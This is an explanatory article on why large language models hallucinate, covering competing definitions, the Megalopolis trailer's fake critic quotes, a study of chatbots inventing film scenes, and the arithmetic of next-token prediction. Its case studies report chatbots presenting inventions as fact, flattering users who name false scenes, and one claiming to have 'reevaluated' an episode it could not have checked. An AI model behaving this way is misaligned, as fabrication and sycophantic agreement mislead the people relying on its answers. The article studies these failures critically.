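# Hallucination in large language models: why they invent facts, and whether newer models do it less

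## What counts as a hallucination in a language model?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. The term applies mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write fluently on almost any subject whether or not the content is correct. Made-up content that the user asked for, such as a short story, does not count.

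*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a Nature paper from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, opens with an example. On 11 November 2025, the researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three answered wrongly. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, said that the letters can mean different things but that one of the most common meanings is "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that this was a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A diagram in the paper shows "Production Guild of Great Britain", evidently the expansion the researchers had in mind, along with "I don't know", which a reliable human assistant might have said.

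Claude's answer doesn't fit the letters, since it has no B. ChatGPT opens cautiously, but only about how many meanings the letters have, and the one meaning it then gives is invented. Three answers are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show what a hallucination looks like. It is specific and confident, and a reader who doesn't already know the answer couldn't tell from the wording that it is wrong.

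### What the model has to go on

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, describe this procedure in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They add that the software doesn't always have to pick the most probable token. A setting called temperature controls how readily it picks less probable ones, and doing so some of the time makes the prose more varied and more human.

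The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text (billions of web pages, in ChatGPT's case). An automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text much as autocomplete does on a phone. It may well respond to a question with a list of more questions instead of an answer. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers and with rewards, some of which depend on people's judgments of its responses. They also use this stage to reduce the falsehoods that remain after pretraining.

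Neither stage builds a database. Without a search tool, a model answers from its weights and from whatever text the conversation contains, and it looks nothing up. There is no entry for PGGB that it could find or fail to find. The expansion comes out of the same computation as any other run of tokens, and that computation favours what is plausible, which a wrong expansion can be. Kalai and colleagues draw the contrast when they discuss invented references to books and articles, a prominent kind of hallucination: a plain database of titles, filled from the same training data, would be more reliable than the neural network. (Whether the three chatbots could have searched the web for PGGB is unclear. The paper's one sentence on the matter makes no sense as printed, and most likely means that they chose not to search or had no means to.)

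Training also stops at some date, the model's knowledge cut-off. The weights take in nothing after it.

### Borderline cases

If a user asks for a story about a country called Freedonia, a model can invent a capital city for it without hallucinating, because it asserts nothing about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a different case, in which a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The model also has an encyclopedia entry explaining that Freedonia is an invented country in the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. If the model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, it hallucinates, because the user asked a question and the model presented an invention as fact. Claims about a work of fiction can also be true or false. Whether *Duck Soup* contains a given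 scene can be checked just as a date of birth can, even though the events in the film are imaginary.

Some people in the industry use the word more loosely. *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien, 2023), quotes the president of Jasper AI, a firm whose software writes marketing pitches, calling hallucinations "an added bonus" because they gave customers ideas they would never have had. Those customers asked the software to invent ideas, so the results are hallucinations only if the pitch makes a false claim about the product.

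A copied misprint is harder to classify. Suppose a model summarises a leaflet that says Google was founded in 2001, when the correct year is 1998. If the model writes that the leaflet gives 2001, its statement is true, but if it gives 2001 as fact, the statement is false and the definition covers it, although the model invented nothing. Errors in the training data raise the same problem on a larger scale, and researchers disagree about how to classify them. Kalai and colleagues say that falsehoods in training data can cause hallucinations, so for them a repeated error can be one. But *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta, does not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if the statement is false.

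Bang and colleagues separate "factuality", meaning agreement with the world, from "hallucination", meaning disagreement with what the model had access to, because the two problems need different fixes. If a model repeats a common error, it has learned its material properly and needs better material, such as documents retrieved when the question is asked. A model that fills a gap with an invention needs to learn to decline to answer, which does not add to its knowledge.

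Bang and colleagues apply the same rule to outdated facts. A model with a cut-off in September 2023, asked for the latest Summer Olympics, names Tokyo, though Paris has hosted the Games since. They count this as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. The plainer definition does count it as a hallucination, because it is a false statement presented as fact, yet nobody would say that the model made Tokyo up. The stricter definition is harder to apply, because outsiders can check a claim against the world but usually cannot inspect a training set. To build their tests, Bang and colleagues have to assume that most advanced models trained on Wikipedia. To test for gaps in knowledge, they ask about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, which one model described as known for its unique collections of novels.

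Genuine opinions don't count as hallucinations. No fact could refute "The film drags", but facts could refute "Most critics thought the film drags", so a model can hallucinate that claim. Liu and colleagues would mark a claim that no one can evaluate as unknown instead of counting it as an error. They treat hedges similarly. "X is likely true" is too vague to be wrong, whereas evidence can count for or against "X is 70% likely".

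The definition of hallucination concerns only the text, so it doesn't distinguish an honest error from a lie, in which the speaker says what he believes to be false and wants the listener to believe it. Telling them apart would require evidence about what goes on inside the model. The definition also excludes lucky guesses. A blind guess at a stranger's birthday is right about one time in 365, and when it is, no hallucination has occurred, even though the model did nothing different from the other 364 times. Several critics of the word "hallucination" dislike it for this reason.

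### The supplied text and the world

Researchers originally judged hallucinations against a source text rather than facts about the world. Liu and colleagues trace the term, in research on language generation, to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. Chatbots often answer without a source document, and as they spread, the standard shifted from the source text to facts about the world.

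Both standards are still in use, and the same sentence can be a hallucination under one but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summarization might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies question answering might call it correct.

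Researchers classify hallucinations as *intrinsic* or *extrinsic*, but they define *extrinsic* in two ways. In the older usage, as described in the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source document, while an extrinsic one adds something that the document neither confirms nor rules out. Bang and colleagues keep both terms but define an extrinsic hallucination as one that conflicts with the training data. A true detail that a model adds to a summary from its own weights is therefore extrinsic in the older sense but may not be a hallucination in the newer one.

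The other distinction is between *faithfulness* and *factuality*. A faithful answer sticks to the supplied text and the user's instructions, and a factual answer agrees with the world. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a clear example of an answer that is factual but not faithful. The supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model answers 1998, which is correct. If it had answered 2001, it would have been faithful to the text but wrong about the world.

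Some of this conflict goes away when we look at what the user asked. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. They call this a hallucination that may nevertheless be factual. But "Paris" is a false answer to that question, because it misreports the document. Without the words "according to the document", the question would be about the Games, and "Paris" would be the answer most users want. The conflict remains when a user pastes in a text and does not say whether the model should answer from the text or from the facts.

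Liu and colleagues try to make that choice explicit. Every test of hallucination, they argue, assumes a *reference world* $W$ (what counts as true: a document, a database, the real world), a *view* (how much of it the model can see) and a *conflict policy* $P$ (which source wins when two disagree). Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the model's output and $C(y)$ the set of factual claims that a user can find in $y$. A truth function $T$ marks each claim $c$ as true, false or unknown. Then $y$ contains a hallucination if and only if

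$$T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false} \quad \text{for at least one } c \in C(y).$$

Suppose a model with no documents to consult says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels of alienation and surrealism. The answer can still be checked against the Nobel records, which show that Jon Fosse won. Murakami's novels do have those themes, but one false claim is enough to make the whole answer a hallucination. Under this rule, a page with one wrong date counts the same as a page with twenty inventions, and a long answer has more chances to fail than a short one.

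The everyday definition is one version of the formula. It uses the real world as the reference, and the real world overrides a supplied text unless the question is about that text. Other researchers choose a different reference or a different rule for conflicts. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences between scores on existing tests therefore partly reflect different definitions of hallucination.

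### The dispute over the word

"Hallucination" is the established term, and researchers who use it mostly mean only that a model has produced a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods". In psychology, however, a person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to what the metaphor implies. In Scientific American, they give the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there because his eyesight, which normally keeps him in touch with the world, has failed him. Saying that a chatbot hallucinates therefore suggests that a faculty that usually tracks the truth has misfired. They argue that a chatbot has no such faculty. The same process produces all of its text, and that process has not broken down when the text is false.

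Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed the word "bullshit" in 2024, in the sense used by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who keeps track of it in order to hide it. They are confident that the program's output is "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, because a program cannot care about anything. They are more tentative about calling it "hard" bullshit, which would require the program to have something like an intention to pass itself off as a speaker who is conveying facts. On either version, true output is bullshit as much as false output is, because the program is designed to produce convincing text. They also think the word "hallucination" is harmful because it encourages people to see a mind in the program and shifts blame away from the companies and users responsible.

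Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account of models as indifferent to truth is a reasonable description of how a model picks each token. It fits training as a whole less well, because developers use post-training to reduce falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can reply that a bullshitter may be right more often than not and still be indifferent to the truth. That may be true, but "bullshit" then describes an attitude and is little help in predicting which answers will be wrong.

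"Confabulation" does better in this respect. Psychiatrists use it for a person who fills a gap in memory with a falsehood they believe, as Willison (2023) explains in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*. The word implies that the model lacks knowledge and fills the gap fluently, which fairly describes the PGGB answers, and Kalai and colleagues themselves write of "confabulated acronyms". But it still attributes belief and memory to the machine. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three terms for this reason. They argue that the human mind is the wrong place to look for a metaphor, and that none of the three terms helps anyone understand a chatbot's factual errors.

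Willison, a software developer, thinks the choice of term is a secondary question. He accepts that models have no intent, and calls them "fancy matrix arithmetic". He would still tell the public that ChatGPT will lie to them, because a blunt warning gets through to people in a way that a lecture on psychiatric vocabulary doesn't. Decades of science fiction have taught people to expect a computer that is never wrong, and he had watched users believe invented summaries of web pages that the model had never opened. His warning is hard to fault. Taken as an explanation of the errors, it would wrongly suggest a motive, but Willison doesn't offer it as an explanation.

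Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, goes furthest. She told O'Brien that language models only ever make things up, and that when the result is correct, "that is by chance". On this view hallucination has no separate cause, because the model does the same thing whether it is right or wrong, and the fault lies in using a system that models likely strings of words for jobs that need facts. That is why she called the problem unfixable. She has a point about the process, as the lucky birthday guess shows, but chance alone would not explain which answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely make mistakes about facts the training text repeats many times, such as the capitals of countries or Einstein's birthday, and that errors are concentrated in details that appear only once. Bender also predicted that better-tuned models would still fail, probably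 on obscure matters where readers would find the errors harder to notice, which fits the same pattern.

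## What happens when a model writes about a film?

When a user asks a chatbot to review a film, the result can be fluent, mostly accurate and still describe a scene that isn't in the film. Here is a constructed example, not the output of any model:

> Robin Williams has one of his finest parts in Gus Van Sant's *Good Will Hunting* (1997) as Sean Maguire, a therapist in Boston. The turning point comes one night when Sean drives Will to the airport and tells him about his estranged sister, Colleen. Critics at the time called the scene the heart of the film.

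The first sentence is right about the director, the year, the actor and the character, and "one of his finest parts" is an opinion. The rest is false. The film has no Colleen and no drive to the airport with Sean, so critics cannot have praised that scene.

In May 2024, a writer named Rook quoted an example of the same mixture on his blog. He had asked ChatGPT for films and television programmes with man-eating plants in them, then watched everything on the list. Many had no such plant. When he complained about an episode of *The Munsters*, ChatGPT apologised and gave him a corrected list that included "Home". ChatGPT correctly identified it as the second episode of the fourth season of *The X-Files*, and said it had "a disturbing scene involving a man-eating plant in a greenhouse". Rook replied that this episode had no plants either, and ChatGPT apologised again.

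He then asked which episode of *Land of the Giants* features man-eating plants. ChatGPT named one and described the crew of the spaceship Spindrift struggling to survive among giant carnivorous plants. When he asked whether it was sure, it immediately withdrew the claim and said it had reevaluated the episode. ChatGPT almost certainly had no recording to check, so it probably made up the reevaluation too.

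### The *Megalopolis* trailer

On 21 August 2024 the film studio Lionsgate released a trailer for *Megalopolis*, a science-fiction epic by Francis Ford Coppola that had received lukewarm reviews at the Cannes festival. According to Screen Daily, the campaign was meant to remind audiences that critics had once been cold towards some of Coppola's most admired films. The trailer showed harsh quotations attributed to famous critics. Pauline Kael of The New Yorker had supposedly called *The Godfather* "diminished by its artsiness", and Andrew Sarris of The Village Voice had supposedly dismissed it as "a sloppy, self-indulgent movie". Michigan Public (2024) lists another quotation, attributed to Vincent Canby of The New York Times, that called *Apocalypse Now* "hollow at the core".

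Bilge Ebiri, a critic at Vulture, couldn't find the lines in the original reviews. Kael had loved *The Godfather*. Her review, whose opening TheWrap reprints, begins by calling the film a great example of what can come from "a merger of commerce and art", which is close to the opposite of the complaint in the trailer. The trailer also quoted Owen Gleiberman, one of the critics still alive, as calling *Bram Stoker's Dracula* "a beautiful mess". He denied writing that, but said he wished he had.

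Lionsgate withdrew the trailer the same day, apologised to the critics and to Coppola, and admitted that it had not vetted the material properly. News broke two days later that it had parted ways with Eddie Egan, the marketing consultant who had supplied the quotations. A new trailer followed in early September.

The origin of the quotations is less certain than some of the coverage suggests. Unnamed sources told Screen Daily that Egan had compiled a document of review snippets that he and the studio thought were genuine, and that AI-generated content had somehow misled them. Lionsgate would not comment. Variety wrote only that AI appeared to be the source, in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Fabricates More than Fake Legal Authorities* quotes. The Decoder's *Marketing consultant loses job because he doesn't understand generative AI* states as fact that Egan used ChatGPT, which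 goes beyond the evidence. A September report in the Los Angeles Times, reprinted in West Hawaii Today as *‘We screwed up’* (2024), still described the matter as unclear.

Several journalists tried to reproduce the quotations. Variety asked ChatGPT for negative criticism of Coppola's work by well-known reviewers and got answers strikingly similar to the lines in the trailer. A test in Gizmodo's *Lionsgate Admits Using Fake Quotes in New Megalopolis Trailer* produced almost the same phrase about *Dracula*, "style over substance", that the trailer had attributed to Roger Ebert. That match is weak evidence because the phrase is a cliché. Ebert had also used it about Tim Burton's *Batman*, according to SlashFilm's *Lionsgate Deletes Francis Ford Coppola's Megalopolis Trailer After Unexpected Controversy*, so a person with muddled notes could have made this mistake without a chatbot. The tests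 show that ChatGPT could have written the quotations, and the unnamed sources make it likely that some chatbot did.

The tests are better evidence about hallucination than the trailer, because we know what the journalists typed. Lainey Gossip entered "quote about The Godfather by Pauline Kael" and got back a line calling the film "a beautiful but ultimately shallow movie". The site hadn't asked for a bad review, and Kael's real review contains plenty to quote. Futurism found that asking ChatGPT for a negative quotation was enough to get a fake one, and that telling it the quotation wasn't real only produced more fakes.

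A request for harsh reviews could explain why Kael was presented as hostile, but it can't explain why the wording was invented. Sarris did dislike *The Godfather*, as World of Reel relays from Ebiri's article, and Canby had mixed feelings about *Apocalypse Now*, but the quotes attributed to them were still fake.

### Asking about scenes that do not exist

Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh, a computer scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, noticed a related problem while talking to ChatGPT about *Good Will Hunting*. He recounts in an article carried by Stuff (2026) that he asked ChatGPT for its favourite scene and then asked, "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one in vivid detail.

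In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025), his research group put the question to twelve models from five companies, asking about roughly 1,000 of the top-rated films on the website IMDb. Each conversation began by checking that the model knew the film and asking about its favourite characters and scene. The next message asked about the scene with the Hitler reference, and a follow-up insisted that the user meant a scene with an explicit reference to Hitler. Another model, Mistral Large, then judged whether each reply claimed that such a scene exists. Its judgments matched human ones fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.82 for the first question and 0.91 for the follow-up.

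A search of scripts and subtitles found Hitler's name in 11.6% of the films, so a "yes" isn't always wrong. Dutta and colleagues also report what share of the real references each model confirmed, and what share of its confirmations were correct. The last column below is calculated from those two figures. All numbers are percentages, and the last two columns cover the whole conversation.

| Model | Films where it affirmed a scene at the first question | Films where it affirmed one by the follow-up | Real references it confirmed | Films without a reference where it affirmed one |
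|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 30 | about 7 |
| Grok 4 | 34.1 | 39.3 | 77 | about 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 55.7 | 83 | about 52 |
| GPT-5 | 46.1 | 67.9 | 89 | about 65 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 58.5 | 77.3 | 96 | about 75 |

Claude Opus 4 invented far fewer scenes than the other models, but it also failed to confirm 70% of the real references to Hitler. Part of its good result therefore seems to come from rarely confirming such scenes at all, rather than from knowing the films better. The other models confirmed too many scenes. GPT-5 confirmed nearly all the real references, but about 85% of the scenes it confirmed were for films that never mention Hitler. A model can also be right that a film mentions Hitler but invent the scene in which the reference appears.

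KhudaBukhsh suggests that ChatGPT accepted the premise because references to Hitler are fairly common in films. The group's other tests don't fit this explanation very well. Only 4.5% of the films mention dinosaurs, yet DeepSeek Reasoner affirmed a scene with a dinosaur reference in 83.9% of all the films, a higher rate than for Hitler. Grok 4's results do fit, since its rate was lower for dinosaurs, at 22.1%. Insisting in a follow-up raised GPT-4o's dinosaur rate from 25% to 64.7%, but Grok 4's by less than a percentage point.

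In a second experiment, the models wrote the false claims themselves. Dutta and colleagues asked one model from each company to write two true and two false statements about the events of each film. They then gave the statements back without the labels and asked the model to answer yes, no or "I don't know". Finally, in a new conversation, the user presented the model's two false statements as favourite scenes.

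When asked directly, the models were good at telling their own true statements from their false ones. Their definite answers matched their original labels between 92% and 99% of the time. In the favourite-scene conversation, DeepSeek accepted 64.6% of the false scenes and Gemini 58.7%, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5, 11.2% for Grok and very few for Claude. The models had correctly rejected most of these accepted scenes when asked about them directly.

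DeepSeek made up a scene for *The Shawshank Redemption* in which the prisoner Red hides in a laundry truck and gets caught. When the user later named it as a favourite, DeepSeek called it "a gut-wrenching, underrated moment". Gemini congratulated a user on choosing a scene that isn't in *3 Idiots*, and it used phrases such as "great pick" and "fantastic choice" far more often than Claude did. Claude was more likely to say that it didn't recall the scene and explain what happens in the film.

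In one experiment, GPT-5 invented a Hitler reference in about two-thirds of the films without one, but in the other it accepted few of its own false scenes. One likely reason is that many of those scenes contradict the plot. A model that has learned that Andy Dufresne gets away at the end of *The Shawshank Redemption* can reject a scene in which the police recapture him. A passing mention of Hitler wouldn't contradict the plot, so the model would need to know every line of dialogue to rule it out.

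The favourite-scene figures depend on the models' own labels, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that a statement a model labelled false might occasionally be true. The group tested the models through the interface for programmers, and RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* notes that the chat websites may behave differently. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones. In the peer-reviewed version, Dutta, Dutta and colleagues (2026) add six open models, whose weights anyone can download, and find that they do significantly worse.

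The problem is probably worse for films the models have less information about. When the five models checked one another's statements, they agreed most about Hollywood films, less about other world cinema and least about Bollywood.

### Why a review invites invention

The details in these cases sort as follows:

| Case | Right | Invented or misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed review of *Good Will Hunting* | Director, year, actor, main character | The drive, the sister, the critics' verdict |
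| ChatGPT on *The X-Files* | Series, episode title, season and number | The man-eating plant |
| Kael on *The Godfather* | Critic, magazine, film | The wording and the verdict |
| Sarris on *The Godfather* | Critic, newspaper, film, a low opinion of it | The wording |
| Ebert on *Bram Stoker's Dracula* | Critic, and a phrase he had used | The film he used it about |
| Grok 4 on *Rockstar*, a Bollywood film | Hitler's failure to get into art school | A line of dialogue about it |

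The correct details are mostly famous names, titles and dates, while the invented ones are specific to a single scene or review, which fits the pattern Kalai and colleagues observed. The correct details also make the invented ones easier to believe. Grok 4 made up the line "they failed Hitler in painting, and he painted the world with blood" for *Rockstar*. Hitler did fail the entrance exams of the Vienna Academy of Fine Arts twice, so a reader who looked up that part would find it was true.

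A film review needs specific details. It should describe a scene or two, single out a performance and perhaps quote a line or another critic. The model hasn't watched the film and may have learned about it only from plot summaries and other people's reviews. If it kept to what those texts reliably establish about a lesser-known film, the result might read like a catalogue entry rather than the review the user asked for.

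Invented details are also hard for users to notice, because people often read reviews before deciding whether to see a film. A quick search can confirm who directed a film, but to show that a scene doesn't exist, someone has to watch the whole film, as Rook did, or search its script.

Expert readers also missed invented quotations. A critic at The Bulwark was surprised by the Kael quotation in the *Megalopolis* trailer, because he knew that she had raved about *The Godfather*. He also noticed that the trailer credited John Simon's verdict on *Apocalypse Now* to National Review, which Simon joined only some years later. He let both points go because he assumed that a studio wouldn't make up quotations. Judging a quotation by its style is unreliable too. Lainey Gossip was sure that Ebert would never have written anything as pedantic as "a triumph of style over substance", a line that SlashFilm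 traces to his review of *Batman*.

### Invention and agreement

In some of these cases the model made a false claim unprompted, and in others it went along with a false claim from the user. Rook had asked for programmes with man-eating plants, some of which exist, and ChatGPT wrongly included "Home" without any prompting. The Hitler question, by contrast, assumes a scene that most of the films lack. A reply that accepts a false assumption is still a hallucination, even though the user supplied part of it. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them *sycophancy*.

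The size of that part varies. When a user describes a false scene in full, the model has little to do except agree, although Gemini and DeepSeek often added praise and interpretation. But a user who asks about "the scene with the Hitler reference" supplies only the idea, so the model has to invent the characters' words and the setting. Rook's question about *Land of the Giants* worked the same way, as does a request for Kael's negative remarks about a film she loved.

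Neutral wording helps with false premises. According to RIT, a chatbot asked plainly whether *Good Will Hunting* refers to Hitler will most likely answer correctly that it doesn't. The high scores for direct questions in the second experiment support this, although those questions also allowed "I don't know" as an answer, which may have helped. Neutral wording doesn't prevent unprompted invention, though, since the neutral request for a Kael quotation still produced a fake one.

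A model can also reject a false premise and make a mistake of its own in the same reply. Dutta and colleagues list an exchange about *The Godfather* as an example of a model resisting the user. GPT correctly denies that Michael Corleone takes Kay to Sicily for their honeymoon, but says he marries her early in their relationship. In the film, he marries her only after he returns from Sicily, where his first wife was killed. The researchers counted such replies as successes because they had Mistral Large judge only whether the model had accepted the user's scene.

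## How does predicting the next token produce a false detail?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to review *The Salt Orchard*, an invented title standing in for any little-known film. The reply so far ends with "directed by". The model uses the request and the unfinished reply to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the reply and repeats these steps until it picks a special token that marks the end.

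*Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) calls this process irrevocable because the model can't revise a token once the software has drawn it. The paper proposes a method that goes back over recent tokens and sometimes replaces them, but most models don't use such a method. A model can still write "sorry, that was wrong" later, but the wrong name stays in the text.

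Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, so the probability of a whole reply is a product. If $x$ is the request and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the reply, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

When a name takes several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens, each given the ones before it. If the three tokens of a director's name have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.75, the whole name has a probability of 0.30.

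### What pretraining measures

Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower a penalty called the loss. For each token that the writer actually used, the loss is

$$\ell_t = -\ln P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If the model gave the token the writer used a probability of 0.30, the loss is 1.20. At 0.01 the loss is 4.61, and at 1 it is zero. The losses for all the tokens in a document add up to minus the log of the probability the model gives the whole document. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this whole-document loss in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded their Nature paper.

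The training loss is calculated from the model's probabilities and the token that came next, with no term for whether the sentence is true. If a reviewer in the training data credited a film to the wrong director, giving the wrong name more probability lowers the model's loss. Training favors true statements only to the extent that the text does. Writers mostly get directors' names right, so a model that predicts what they wrote will mostly get them right too.

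### A worked example

Suppose a user asks who directed *The Salt Orchard*, describing it as a Norwegian drama from 1974, and the training data hardly mention the film. The model can limit the possible answers to directors who fit that description, but it can't identify the right one. The names and numbers below are made up, and for simplicity only five names are possible.

| Name | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0 |
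|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Aaberg | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Kari Solvang | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Odd Myrvold | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Tor Engeset | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Liv Haugdal | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Chance that the reply names the right director | 22.5% | 24.4% | 30% |

If the model is calibrated, its probabilities match how often it is right. Across 100 films for which its most likely name for the director has a probability of 0.30, that name is right for about 30 films and wrong for about 70. The reader can't see this probability, because "directed by Nils Aaberg" looks the same whether the name had a probability of 0.30 or 0.999.

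Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because overconfidence increases its loss. Suppose the model gave Aaberg a probability of 0.96 and each of the other four names 0.01, while the five names were right as often as the second column shows. Its average loss would be about 3.24, compared with 1.54 for the probabilities in the table. Kalai and colleagues generalize this argument. If raising or lowering all the probabilities above some threshold would reduce the loss, training hasn't yet reached a minimum, and a model flexible enough to make that adjustment will tend to make it. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that uses rewards. The example therefore describes a base model better than a finished chatbot.

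When a model lacks the name of a film's director, the honest reply is "I don't know", but training favors giving a name. People who publish film reviews usually know the director's name or can look it up, and a reviewer who can't find it will probably write a sentence that doesn't need it. A name therefore almost always follows "directed by" in the training text, and a base model that gave much probability to "someone I can't identify" would have a higher loss. "I don't know" does appear in the training text, in forum replies for instance, but it reflects gaps in the writer's knowledge, which don't indicate what facts the model's weights lack. The model learns to write like people who have the information, even when it lacks that information.

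### Why lowering the temperature doesn't cure it

Temperature changes how the software turns scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values widen the gaps between them. A temperature of 0.5, for instance, squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to one. Temperature 0 is shorthand for always taking the most likely token. In the example, going from 1 to 0 raises the chance of a correct name from 22.5% to 30%, but most reviews still name the wrong director, and they all name the same one.

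Repetition can make an error harder to notice. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the real date is in autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers would suspect a guess. At temperature 0 the model would probably have given the same wrong date three times. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, says that a low temperature makes the output more repeatable but can't prevent hallucinations that come from missing or incorrect associations in the weights.

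Experimental results mostly match the worked example. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about little-known facts, using four recent open models. The share of questions with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it was 16.0% at temperature 1 and 15.8% at temperature 0. The worked example implies a modest gain at temperature 0, but none appeared, possibly because post-training had already concentrated these models' probabilities on a few tokens.

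Temperature also matters little when the model has been given a document that contains the answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. For a given model, though, the best and worst temperatures rarely differed by more than 3 percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70.

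*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) seems to contradict this. In its tests, accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, and some small models lost over 60% of their accuracy. But the tests used only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so accuracy had little room to rise. They show that a high temperature can make a model give wrong answers to questions it can otherwise answer correctly, but not that a low temperature can supply facts it lacks.

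### How errors add up

A review needs more than a director. Suppose it states ten checkable details, and each has the same chance $p$ of being right regardless of the others. The chance that the whole review is faultless is $p^{10}$, which is 35% if $p$ is 0.9 and about 3% if $p$ is 0.7. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task can get before success becomes less likely than failure:

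$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

If a model gets each detail right 90% of the time, the chance that a review contains no errors falls below 50% at the seventh detail. At 99% accuracy, that happens at the 69th. A small improvement in accuracy per detail therefore greatly increases how much a model can write without a mistake.

Some critics have applied the same arithmetic to tokens and concluded that autoregressive models, which predict each token from those before it, can't produce long texts reliably. The computer scientist Yann LeCun titled a 2023 slide "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token had an independent 1% chance of ruining the text, more than 99% of 500-token texts would be ruined.

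*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that most of the risk falls on a few key tokens, while grammar and the surrounding text leave little room for error in the rest. In "directed by Nils Aaberg", the word "by" is almost certain to be right, and nearly all the risk is in the name. The paper also points out that models routinely correct themselves partway through a text, which the simple formula rules out. This is a good answer to the argument about tokens, but a review with ten shaky details is still at risk, because those details are the key tokens.

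Treating details as independent is also only an approximation, because a model that has little information about a film is likely to get several things wrong at once. Suppose it gets every detail right for half the films it reviews and 80% of details right for the other, more obscure half. It still gets 90% of details right overall, but 55% of its ten-detail reviews are faultless, rather than the 35% expected if each detail independently had a 90% chance of being right. All the errors are in the reviews of the obscure films.

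Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured how errors were distributed in biographies that GPT-4o wrote of 183 people. They split each biography into single facts and checked these against Wikipedia and, where that failed, Google. The checks supported 94.5% of the facts when they asked for 100 words and 90.5% when they asked for around 500. Even with accuracy this high, a long biography will probably contain an error because it states so many facts. In one of the experiments, the biographies contained about 60 facts after the opening sentence, and 91% of these were correct. If errors were independent, only about 3 biographies in 1,000 would get all 60 right.

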